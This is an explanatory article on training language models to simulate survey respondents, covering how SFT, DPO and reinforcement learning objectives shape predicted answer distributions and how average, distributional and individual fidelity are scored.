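# Training language models to predict average human judgments, and what happens to individual differences

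## Averages, distributions and individual answers

A simulator is a language model that predicts how people would respond to an item, such as a survey question, a statement to agree or disagree with, or a text to score. Researchers usually also give the model a persona, which is a description of the person whose answer they want. It can range from a few demographic facts to a long record of that person's answers in earlier surveys. Some simulators are commercial chatbots given a prompt, while others have had further training on human ratings, survey answers or experimental results. This training usually moves predictions closer to the average human answer, but the model may still understate how much people disagree or wrongly predict who holds which opinion.

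Academic social scientists built the early simulators, and polling firms and start-ups have since joined them. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) describes a typical project. Starting in fall 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel sat for in-depth interviews. Gallup then worked with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, to create simulated respondents from the interviews. Simile also sells companies simulated consumers to survey in place of real market research, and it raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). A competitor, Aaru, trains on records of behavior because its cofounder considers them more objective than survey answers, though he did not tell Fortune (2026) how the system works.

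Most researchers want a simulator to help them prepare studies with human participants, not to replace the participants. A survey designer can use one to try out questions, decide which groups to over-sample and test the analysis code before paying for the real survey. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) propose these uses in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. An experimenter can screen twenty hypotheses and test only the promising ones on human participants. Gallup considers simulated answers useful for pre-testing questionnaires but rules them out for its published population estimates.

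Automatic rating is a different use, and a much larger one inside AI companies. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies and use them to train a reward model, which then scores far more new replies than any team of human raters could. The reward model is in effect a simulator, since its score predicts what a person would prefer.

### From a question to a probability for each answer

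Given some text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give the example of "Can you come", which is likely to be followed by "home" and unlikely to be followed by "bananas". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. A persona works the same way, by changing the text before the answer and so shifting the probabilities of the possible answers. Even a very small change can be enough. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

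Suh and colleagues use a survey question about how likely a woman is to lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. Options A to D run from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and E is a refusal to answer. The prompt states that the respondent lives in the South, gives the question and its options, and stops where the answer should begin. The researcher then reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter. These probabilities form a response distribution, which the researcher can compare with the shares of real Southerners who chose each option. Keeping only the most probable letter would give a point prediction and discard everything the model had represented about disagreement.

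The researcher can also let the model write an answer. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, and the researcher repeats this over many personas and counts the results. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, the draws follow those probabilities at temperature 1. At 0.7, the value Argyle and colleagues used, the probabilities become about 77% and 23%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%.

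Researchers can also ask the model to write out the percentages, which can give a very different result from drawing answers one by one. In an experiment from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a chatbot-style model answered A in all 200 repeated calls. When asked for the distribution in a single call, the same model correctly gave 70% for A and 30% for B. Counting simulated respondents can therefore miss disagreement that the model is able to describe.

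### How training changes the probabilities

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that a model gives to recorded answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) build each prompt from a persona, the experimental condition and the question, and use the participant's actual response as the target. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that response. If 100 people share a persona and 70 of them answered A, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.7. A model that gives A 0.99 receives a large penalty for each of the 30 people who answered something else. SFT can therefore,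 in principle, teach a model how much people with the same persona disagree.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. For some pairs, Kolluri and colleagues used a participant's own answer as the preferred one and rejected a different answer that someone with another persona had given to the same question under the same condition. DPO does not directly train the model's probabilities to match the shares of people who gave each answer.

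In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a scoring rule or a second model assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how chatbot developers apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning in several stages. Anyone who builds a simulator from a finished chatbot starts with answer probabilities that those stages have changed, for reasons that had little to do with predicting surveys.

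### The item mean and the deviation

When judging a simulator, it helps to split each human answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that item, and the deviation, which is the person's answer minus that mean. In the invented example below, four people rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each cell shows the answer as the item mean plus or minus the deviation.

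| | Sugary drinks should carry a tax | I enjoy horror films | I trust my neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 = 4 + 2 | 2 = 3 − 1 | 5 = 6 − 1 |
| Ben | 2 = 4 − 2 | 1 = 3 − 2 | 7 = 6 + 1 |
| Chloe | 5 = 4 + 1 | 6 = 3 + 3 | 6 = 6 + 0 |
| Dev | 3 = 4 − 1 | 3 = 3 + 0 | 6 = 6 + 0 |
| Item mean | 4 | 3 | 6 |

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) use this split to define three levels of fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each item to match the human average, so the predictions for the three statements should average 4, 3 and 6. A simulator could meet this requirement for horror films by predicting a 3 for everybody.

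Distributional fidelity requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape around their mean as the human answers. The film ratings in the table are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Predictions of 2, 2, 4 and 4 would have the right average, but they would understate how much opinions differ and miss the enthusiast who gave the 6.

Individual fidelity also requires each person's predicted deviation from the mean to match their real one. If Chloe rates horror films three points above the mean and Ben rates them two points below, the model has to predict those deviations for each of them.

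A simulator can match the distribution of answers perfectly and still predict individuals less accurately than a constant guess. Suppose a simulator predicts all four film ratings correctly, but a filing error then moves every prediction up one row. Ana receives Ben's 1, Ben receives Chloe's 6, Chloe receives Dev's 3, and Dev receives Ana's 2. The predictions are still the same four numbers, so the average is still 3 and any test of spread or shape gives a perfect result. But the predictions now miss by 1, 5, 3 and 1 points, or 2.5 on average, while guessing 3 for everyone would miss by only 1.5.

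Ahn and colleagues ran the same kind of shuffle on real predictions. They used answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave for 1,728 survey participants, with detailed personas, and reassigned them among participants 10,000 times. The squared correlation between predicted and real deviations was 4.44% before shuffling and never exceeded 0.036% afterwards. So the model did use some information about each person, but the squared correlation was small even before shuffling.

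Published evaluations seldom test predictions of individual answers. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers. They classed 35 as checking only the average answer to each question, 11 as checking distributions, and 6 as comparing predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

### Where disagreement comes from

Groups differ in their average answer to an item, people within a group differ from each other, and the same person may give a different answer next month. A simulator can be right about one of these differences and badly wrong about another.

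Differences between groups often account for little of the total variation in answers, even though they get the most attention. Suppose 60% of one group supports a proposal and 40% of another, equally large group does. If 1 stands for support and 0 for opposition, the variance of all the answers is 0.25, and the 20-point gap between the groups contributes 0.01, or 4%, of it. The other 96% is disagreement among members of the same group.

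Suppose a simulator answers "support" for every member of the first group and "oppose" for every member of the second. Its overall support (50%) and total variance (0.25) are both correct, but it has made two divided groups unanimous. Real simulators show milder forms of this error. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

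Models can exaggerate differences between groups as well as compress them, and researchers can't assume in advance which error a model will make. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Their answers for specific groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average. Across countries, the evidence points to compression. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), the answers of every model tested, fine-tuned or not, varied less from country to country than the human data did.

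Disagreement within a group limits how well a short persona can predict an individual's answer. As Kolluri and colleagues point out, people with the same demographic profile can answer the same question differently, so the right prediction for such a profile is a distribution of answers. A longer persona may help tell those people apart if it contains something relevant to the question.

A survey that asks each question once cannot separate changes within a person from differences between people, so researchers need to ask the same people again. In a dataset where participants repeated the same items after a median of about four weeks, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 38.8% of the variation in deviations came from temporary changes within people. A simulator that draws its answers at random can reproduce the amount of this variation across a group, but it cannot predict which way a particular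 person's answer will move.

### From silicon samples to fine-tuning

The current line of work goes back to *Out of One, Many*, a 2022 preprint published in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, without fine-tuning it. For each real participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, they wrote a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and a few other facts. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. They called the result a "silicon sample". Because the backstories came from a nationally representative survey, the method partly corrected for the unrepresentative mix of people who write on the internet.

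The group-level results were close:

| Election | Republican share of the two-party vote, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 figures could not have come from memory of that election's results.

GPT-3's predicted vote matched the participant's reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases, but this is limited evidence that it captured individual differences, because the backstory included the participant's party. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans. Among pure independents, whose vote can't be predicted from party, it was 53% to 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In their broader study of survey answers, Argyle and colleagues stated that they did not expect silicon respondents to match their human counterparts individually. They looked for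 agreement between overall distributions, and they recommended silicon samples for tasks such as piloting question wordings before collecting human data.

Later researchers found that prompting alone often reproduced survey distributions poorly, and several groups turned to training on human responses. Suh and colleagues assembled 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records of how a given group answered a given question. Fine-tuning on this data cut the distance between predicted and real answer shares by 32% to 46% compared with the best other method they tested, and the improvement carried over to a survey from a different institution. Kolluri and colleagues trained on individual responses instead, using 2.9 million from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies kept out of training, their strongest model matched human response distributions 26% better than it had before fine-tuning.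 The best training method depended on the goal, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) greatly improving the match to distributions and direct preference optimization (DPO) giving the highest accuracy on individual responses.

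## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) do well on different tests because they reward different predictions. A developer can train a simulator to predict the average answer to an item, the most common answer, the share of people who chose each answer, or each person's own answer. The training objective, the formula that scores predictions during training, determines which prediction counts as best.

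In an invented example, 100 people who share a persona respond to the item "Drivers should pay to enter the city center". Sixty disagree (1), 30 are unsure (2) and 10 agree (3). Their answers have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.45. In the table below, "conditional" means "among people with the same persona".

| Objective | Best prediction for this item | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.5 | Conditional mean |
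| Absolute error | 1 | Conditional median |
| Exact-match (0–1) accuracy | 1 | Conditional mode, the most common answer |
| Cross-entropy | 60%, 30%, 10% | Conditional distribution |

### What each objective rewards

With squared error, the average penalty for a guess c is the variance of the answers plus (1.5 − c)². The penalty is lowest, at 0.45, for a guess of 1.5, even though nobody can give that answer. A guess of 1 or 2 has a penalty of 0.70.

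Exact-match accuracy scores a prediction 1 if it matches the person's answer and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers "disagree" is right for 60% of these people. If the model instead draws its answers at random, with probabilities q1, q2 and q3, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × q1 + 0.3 × q2 + 0.1 × q3. This is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it can't exceed 0.6. A model that draws answers in the same proportions as people give them has an expected accuracy of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or only 46%.

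Cross-entropy, the usual SFT penalty, is the average negative log-probability of the recorded answers. If a model moves a small amount of probability from "disagree" to "unsure", the penalty rises in proportion to the human share of "disagree" divided by the model's probability for it, and falls in proportion to the same ratio for "unsure". The model can therefore lower the penalty by shifting probability until the ratio is equal for every answer. Since the human shares and the model's probabilities both add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, and the best prediction is exactly the human split of 60/30/10.

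The lowest achievable penalty here is 0.90, using natural logarithms. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the three answers has a penalty of 1.10. An overconfident model that predicts 90/5/5 has a higher penalty of 1.26, even though it correctly identifies the most common answer.

### Why a mean predictor is too narrow

A predictor that gives everyone the conditional mean must have a smaller spread than the population whenever people with the same persona disagree. This follows from the law of total variance:

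variance of all answers = variance of the persona means + average variance within personas

Suppose a second group, equally large, has the opposite views on the road charge: 10% disagree, 30% are unsure and 60% agree. Its mean is 2.5 and its variance is also 0.45. Each group's mean is 0.5 from the overall mean of 2, so the variance between the means is 0.25, and the total variance is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. A mean predictor reproduces only the 0.25. Its spread ratio, the standard deviation of predicted answers divided by that of human answers, is 0.50/0.84, or about 0.60. More training data can't raise this ratio, but a more informative persona can, because it splits people into smaller groups that disagree less among themselves.

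Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, estimated this limit from 462,000 records of the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Ziaei grouped respondents whose persona descriptions were identical except for their exact age, and measured how much the members of each group disagreed. Within a country, a perfect mean predictor would have an average spread ratio of only 0.31. The ratio ranged from 0.08 for a question about the importance of family to 0.47 for one on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

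The law's limit does not apply to a model that predicts the most common answer. In the road-charge example, that model answers 1 for everyone in one group and 3 for everyone in the other. The standard deviation of its answers is 1, higher than the human value of 0.84. If both groups had the same most common answer, the standard deviation of the model's answers would be 0.

### Cross-entropy does not lead to the mean

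Ziaei explains narrow predictions partly by stating that the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy converges to the conditional mean, but that result holds for squared error. The mistake is easy to make because the two results coincide when an item has only two answers, scored 0 and 1, and the mean equals the probability of a 1. With three answers, different distributions can have the same mean. The distributions 60/30/10, 50/50/0 and 75/0/25 all have a mean of 1.5, but only 60/30/10 minimizes the cross-entropy for the road-charge item. A model that has learned both groups' distributions and draws its answers from them reproduces the full variance of 0.70.

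The cross-entropy objective alone can't explain why a model trained with it gives answers that are too similar. One possible cause is how the software picks an answer. Ziaei's main tests used a temperature of zero, so the software always took the most probable answer. This would turn even a perfect 60/30/10 prediction into 100 people who all answer "disagree".

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that a model with nearly optimal cross-entropy produces answers about as diverse as human ones. They measure diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, so a higher value means less diversity. For the road-charge item, the human collision probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The model's collision probability differs from the human one by at most the square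 root of the model's excess cross-entropy, the amount by which its penalty exceeds the lowest achievable one. If the excess is 0.01, the model's collision probability must lie between 0.36 and 0.56.

The theorem applies to cross-entropy over the whole population of answers. A low penalty on the training answers doesn't guarantee the same result, because a model can get a low penalty by memorizing those answers.

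### Training on shares or on individual answers

A developer who knows the shares for a group can train on them directly. Suh and colleagues do this with 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and 22 groups, such as Southerners, Democrats and college graduates. Their objective averages the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over all questions and groups:

KL(human ‖ model) = sum over answers of human share × log(human share ÷ model probability)

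The forward KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the human shares. That entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the forward KL and the cross-entropy have the same optimum. Training on one 60/30/10 target therefore leads, in principle, to the same prediction as training on the 100 separate answers.

The order of the two distributions in the formula affects which mistakes are penalized most. A model that predicts 67/33/0 has an infinite forward KL, because it gives zero probability to an answer that 10% of people gave. The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ human), weights each answer by the model's own probability, so the missing answer adds nothing and the penalty is only about 0.1. Suh and colleagues chose the forward version because it pushes the model to assign probability to every common answer. They also tried training on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how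 far probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Both objectives led to a similar final Wasserstein distance, but KL also works for answers that have no natural order.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions from other waves of the Pew panel. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.173 with the best prompt to 0.106 after fine-tuning. For the larger Llama-3-70B, it fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Guessing that all answers are equally likely gives 0.178, while resampling the real respondents gives 0.031, so the fine-tuned models were still much less accurate than resampling. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, the distance fell from 0.206 to 0.121 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.160 to 0.096 for Llama-3-70B. Across all four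 models and both tests, the averages imply reductions of 32% to 42%, the largest of which is slightly below the 46% that Suh and colleagues give as their upper figure.

The models also learned to use the group named in the prompt. For the 22 groups in the training data, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed an average of 47% of the gap between prompting and the resampling limit. For groups not in the training data, such as particular age bands, it closed 43%.

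In an appendix, Suh and colleagues compare three ways of presenting the same survey results to Llama-2-7B. One-hot targets keep only the group's most common answer, so a 60/30/10 split becomes 100/0/0. Replicated targets turn the shares into 50 or 100 training examples, with each answer appearing in proportion to its share. Explicit targets give the model the shares directly. The table shows the Wasserstein distance for each method, where lower is better.

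| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (best prompt) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| One-hot | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Replicated, 50 examples | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Replicated, 100 examples | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Explicit shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

One-hot training achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Cross-entropy worked as it should in this case, but the one-hot target excluded the answers of the 40% of people who chose something else.

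The results give much weaker support for explicit shares over replicated ones. Suh and colleagues argue that the advantage of explicit shares exceeds the rounding error from replication, which they put at 0.01 for 50 examples and 0.005 for 100. But the gaps in their table are 0.004 and 0.001 on OpinionQA, and 0.009 and 0.002 on the General Social Survey, all smaller than the rounding error. The clear benefit of explicit shares is efficiency, since one training example replaces 50 or 100.

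An experiment outside survey research also found the two kinds of target about equally good. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. They trained one version of each model on the full set of target probabilities and another on repeated random draws. Both methods made the models much better at distributions absent from training. With the same number of training updates, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

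Training on individual answers can teach the model how answers relate to personal details, an advantage that these comparisons can't show. Suppose that the 10 people who support the road charge all cycle to work, and that their full personas mention it. The model can learn to predict "agree" for cyclists from the individual answers, but not from the group's 60/30/10 split, which doesn't record who gave which answer.

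### When each context has only one answer

Detailed personas create their own problem, because with enough detail no two people have the same one. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, call the combination of a persona and a question a context. They point out that most datasets record only one answer for each context, which they treat as a random draw from the distribution of answers the person might give.

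Their first proposition describes what happens if a model is flexible enough to fit every training context separately. For a context with one recorded answer, the cross-entropy penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. The penalty keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so at the lowest possible training penalty, the model is certain of every recorded answer and gives the alternatives no probability.

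To measure how harmful this is, Wang and colleagues define a subjectivity coefficient based on entropy. For a context with K possible answers and true probabilities p, it is

κ = sum over answers of p × log p

The coefficient is 0 if the person would always give the same answer and −log K if all K answers are equally likely. They mostly use a rescaled version, s = −κ/log K, which runs from 0 to 1. For a 60/30/10 distribution, κ is −0.90 and s is 0.90/1.10, or about 0.82.

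The second proposition gives a minimum error for any model that puts all its probability on one answer. The error measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With at least three possible answers,

error ≥ 1 − largest p ≥ (s × log K − log 2) / log(K − 1)

For the road-charge item, the right-hand side is about 0.30. The actual error is 0.4 if the recorded answer is the most common one, 0.7 if it is "unsure" and 0.9 if it is "agree". The unavoidable error is larger when the probabilities are spread more evenly.

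The damage depends on how many answers each context has. Wang and colleagues note in their appendix that with repeated observations of the same context, the conditional distribution again minimizes cross-entropy. If a model exactly reproduces the observed shares from n independent answers, its expected collision probability for the road-charge item is 0.46 + 0.54/n. This is 1 with one answer, about 0.51 with ten, and about 0.465 with a hundred, close to the population value of 0.46. The observed shares are correct on average at every sample size, but a small sample tends to look more unanimous than the population. Skobelev and colleagues derive a general version of this result and show that a model's starting biases can also make it too diverse.

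A real model uses the same weights for every context, so training it on 60 "disagree" answers, 30 "unsure" and 10 "agree" from people with similar personas can teach it something close to 60/30/10 before it memorizes who said what. Replacing each person's answer with the majority answer would prevent this, because all 100 answers would then be "disagree". A single random answer per person is therefore a much better training target than a majority label, provided training stops before the model memorizes individual answers.

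Wang and colleagues tested their argument on 193 people, who each answered 100 survey questions by dividing a set of balls among the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. Training used only the option with the most balls. SFT on these labels still helped. For people absent from the training data, the average total variation distance fell from 0.57 to 0.40. The test is harder than the case the theory covers, because a person's favorite option is not a random draw. Even unlimited data of this kind would not show how often that person would choose something else. Wang and colleagues also propose pooling answers from similar contexts to form a softer target.

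### Pairing one person's answer with another's

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the quantity at the center of DPO as a change in relative odds, measured against the frozen original, or reference, model:

margin = β × (new log-odds of preferred over rejected answer − reference log-odds)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's, and the developer chooses β. The penalty for a pair is −log σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

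Suppose an item has only two answers, A and B, and people with a certain persona split 70/30. Kolluri and colleagues pair each person's answer with a different answer from someone else, so 70% of the pairs prefer A to B and 30% prefer B to A. The average penalty is then an ordinary cross-entropy with two outcomes, and it is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.7. That requires a margin of log(7/3). Dividing by β gives the change in the log-odds, so at the optimum

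new odds of A over B = reference odds × (7/3)^(1/β)

Ziaei used the same kind of pairing with β = 0.05, which makes the exponent 20, and (7/3)²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁷. A reference model that gave A and B equal probability would move to odds of more than 20 million to one in favor of A. Even a reference model that already predicted the correct 70/30 split would move to about 50 million to one.

With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal odds, the optimum would be exactly 70/30. *RLVF* (2024) finds the same pattern for a related training method, where β = 1 recovers the desired distribution and smaller values exaggerate it.

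These figures describe the optimum, which short training may not reach. With β = 0.05, the log-odds have to change by about 17, and Ziaei's models saw each of their 100,000 pairs only once. The calculation still gives the direction of the change, and nothing in the objective stops the change when the model matches the human shares. More data wouldn't close the resulting gap between the model and the human shares, because the gap comes from the objective. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish this kind of gap from errors caused by small samples, which shrink as data grow.

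With three or more answers, the result also depends on who supplies the rejected answer. In the road-charge item, 60% of the persona's group disagree, 30% are unsure and 10% agree. Suppose that in the whole population 60% disagree, 10% are unsure and 30% agree, and that each rejected answer comes from a random person in that population who answered differently. Of every 100 pairs, 60 have "disagree" as the preferred answer, and "unsure" is the rejected answer in a quarter of those, or 15. Another 30 have "unsure" as the preferred answer, and "disagree" is the rejected answer in two thirds of those, or 20. So "unsure" is preferred to "disagree" in 20 pairs and the reverse is true in 15, even though twice as many people in the group disagree as are unsure. With β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds of "unsure" over "disagree" by (4/3)²⁰, or about 300.

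So DPO can favor the answer that sets a group apart over the answer that most of its members give. This could help a model tell people apart, and Kolluri and colleagues suggest that their pairing is why DPO gave the best individual accuracy. It could also make the model exaggerate real differences between groups.

A simpler possible explanation for DPO's higher accuracy is that it makes the model's predictions more concentrated. Kolluri and colleagues define individual accuracy as 1 minus the average absolute error, as a fraction of the answer scale. On studies absent from training, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% after DPO and 69.5% after SFT. For the road-charge item, always predicting "disagree" would score 75%, and drawing answers from the correct distribution would score 67%. Concentration alone could therefore produce a gap of the size they found, even if the model were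 no better at distinguishing individuals.

Wang and colleagues instead formed pairs by treating each person's recorded option as preferred and the remaining options as rejected. DPO then raised the average KL divergence from 4.28 to 6.88, although the total variation distance fell slightly. Extreme odds would produce this pattern, since KL heavily penalizes near-zero probabilities for answers that people do give. Wang and colleagues blame the pairing because it treats as wrong some options that a person might well have chosen.

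### Rewarding popular answers

In reinforcement learning, the reward can be any number the developer can compute, so it seems natural to reward answers according to how many people gave them. Ziaei tried this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The reward for each sampled answer was the share of human respondents in the same country who gave that answer, divided by the share who gave the most common one. For the road-charge item, "disagree" would earn 1, "unsure" 0.5 and "agree" about 0.17.

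A model that always answers "disagree" gets the maximum average reward of 1. A model that matches the human distribution gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, so it can increase its reward by answering "disagree" more often than people do. Ziaei acknowledges that always giving the most common answer maximizes this reward, but calls the result a move towards the conditional mean, when it is a move towards the mode. The spread of the model's answers did fall sharply.

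The same problem affects any reward that depends only on the sampled answer. The average reward weights each possible answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer, so it is highest when the model always gives the answer with the highest reward. Ziaei's other reward, which gave a point for matching the respondent's answer exactly and subtracted points for distance from it, also favors a single answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) covers the general case and uses the term "preference collapse" for a model that ends up giving only the answer with the highest reward.

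Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. According to *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), each answer's probability at the resulting optimum is proportional to its reference probability × e^(reward/β), where β now sets the penalty's strength. Every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some, but the penalty isn't designed to match the human shares. With Ziaei's β of 0.04, a reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "disagree" over "unsure" by e^12.5, or about 270,000. GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group of samples, so its exact optimum can differ.

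To reward the right amount of disagreement, the score for an answer has to depend on how often the model already gives it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) builds such a score by comparing a group of sampled answers with a target distribution. Each answer is scored by how much the model overproduces or underproduces it, because a single score shared by the whole group would become zero when GRPO subtracts the group's average. If a simulator answered "disagree" 80% of the time when the target was 60%, further "disagree" answers would lose points and the rarer answers would gain them. This method substantially reduced the total variation distance on target distributions absent from training. The method needs a known distribution for each training prompt, which surveys can supply for large groups but not for a person who has answered once.

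## Scoring the average, the spread and the individual

A test score favors some predictions over others, just as a training objective does. If a developer trains a simulator to give the most popular answer and then counts how often it matches people's answers, it can score well even though it reproduces none of the disagreement among people. Researchers therefore need several scores and need to know what each one fails to measure.

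Suppose five people answer an item 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the item mean is 3. The table shows scores for four sets of predictions of their answers, each listed in the same order as the people.

| Predictions | Exact match | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 (constant) | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | undefined |
| 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 (shuffled) | 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
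| 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 (cautious) | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 20% | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The cautious predictions have the lowest error but less than half the spread of the human judgments. The shuffled and reversed predictions reproduce the human distribution perfectly but have larger errors than the constant guess.

### Errors on individual answers

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of predictions that equal the person's answer. Researchers often use it to test individual fidelity, but a simulator can do well on it without any information about individuals. If 90% of people give the same answer, predicting that answer for everyone is 90% accurate. The score also penalizes an error of one point as much as an error of four.

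Mean absolute error (MAE) gives credit for coming close:

MAE = sum of |prediction − answer| ÷ number of predictions

Many studies divide the MAE by the range of the answer scale and subtract the result from 1 to get a percentage called normalized accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes this as the field's settled measure of individual fidelity, but warns that a model can score well on it while its answers lose their variance. Weak predictions can also score fairly high. Always guessing the midpoint of the scale scores at least 50%, because no answer is more than half the scale away. For the five people above, it scores 70%.

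### Averages across items

Item-mean fidelity concerns the average prediction for each item, and the usual score for it is a correlation:

correlation of item means = Pearson correlation, across items, between the average human answer and the average prediction

A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, not whether they are equal. If three items have human means of 2, 3 and 4, predicted means of 4, 4.5 and 5 correlate perfectly with them, even though each is at least a point too high. Ahn and colleagues also calculate the average absolute gap between predicted and human item means, which shows this error.

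Mixing response scales can inflate the correlation. If some items run from 1 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, a simulator that knows only the limits of each scale will appear to know which items get higher answers. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by converting every answer to the same range:

rescaled answer = 100 × (answer − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

Similarly, a simulator can rank the options of a single item correctly by popularity and still get their shares wrong. For example, a prediction of 40/35/25 has the same ranking as a true split of 60/30/10. *RADIUS* (2026) scores ranking and shares separately, and finds that simulators generally get the ranking right more easily than the shares.

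### Distributions

The Wasserstein distance tests distributional fidelity. For answers on an ordered scale, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) calculates it from cumulative shares, where F(k) is the share of answers at or below k:

Wasserstein distance = sum over k of |human F(k) − predicted F(k)|

In the five-person example, the human cumulative shares at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The shares for the constant guess of 3 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The absolute differences add up to 1.2, which is the average distance the predictions would have to move along the scale to match the human answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) divides this distance by the number of options minus one, so that the largest possible value is 1. The constant guess then has a distance of 1.2 / 4 = 0.3.

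The calculation ignores who gave which answer, so shuffling or reversing the predictions leaves the distance at 0. It also needs answers with meaningful distances between them, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out. The names of political parties, for example, have no natural order.

A lower Wasserstein distance doesn't always mean a better spread. Ziaei found that fine-tuning reduced the distance even as predictions became narrower, because their averages improved. Ahn and colleagues separate these effects with a related measure, Wasserstein-2, which squares the distance each answer has to move:

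Wasserstein-2 squared = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + difference in shape

For the cautious predictions, the total is 0.80. The means are equal and contribute nothing, the narrow spread contributes 0.61, and the difference in shape contributes 0.19. Stretching these predictions to the human standard deviation would therefore not fully reproduce the human distribution.

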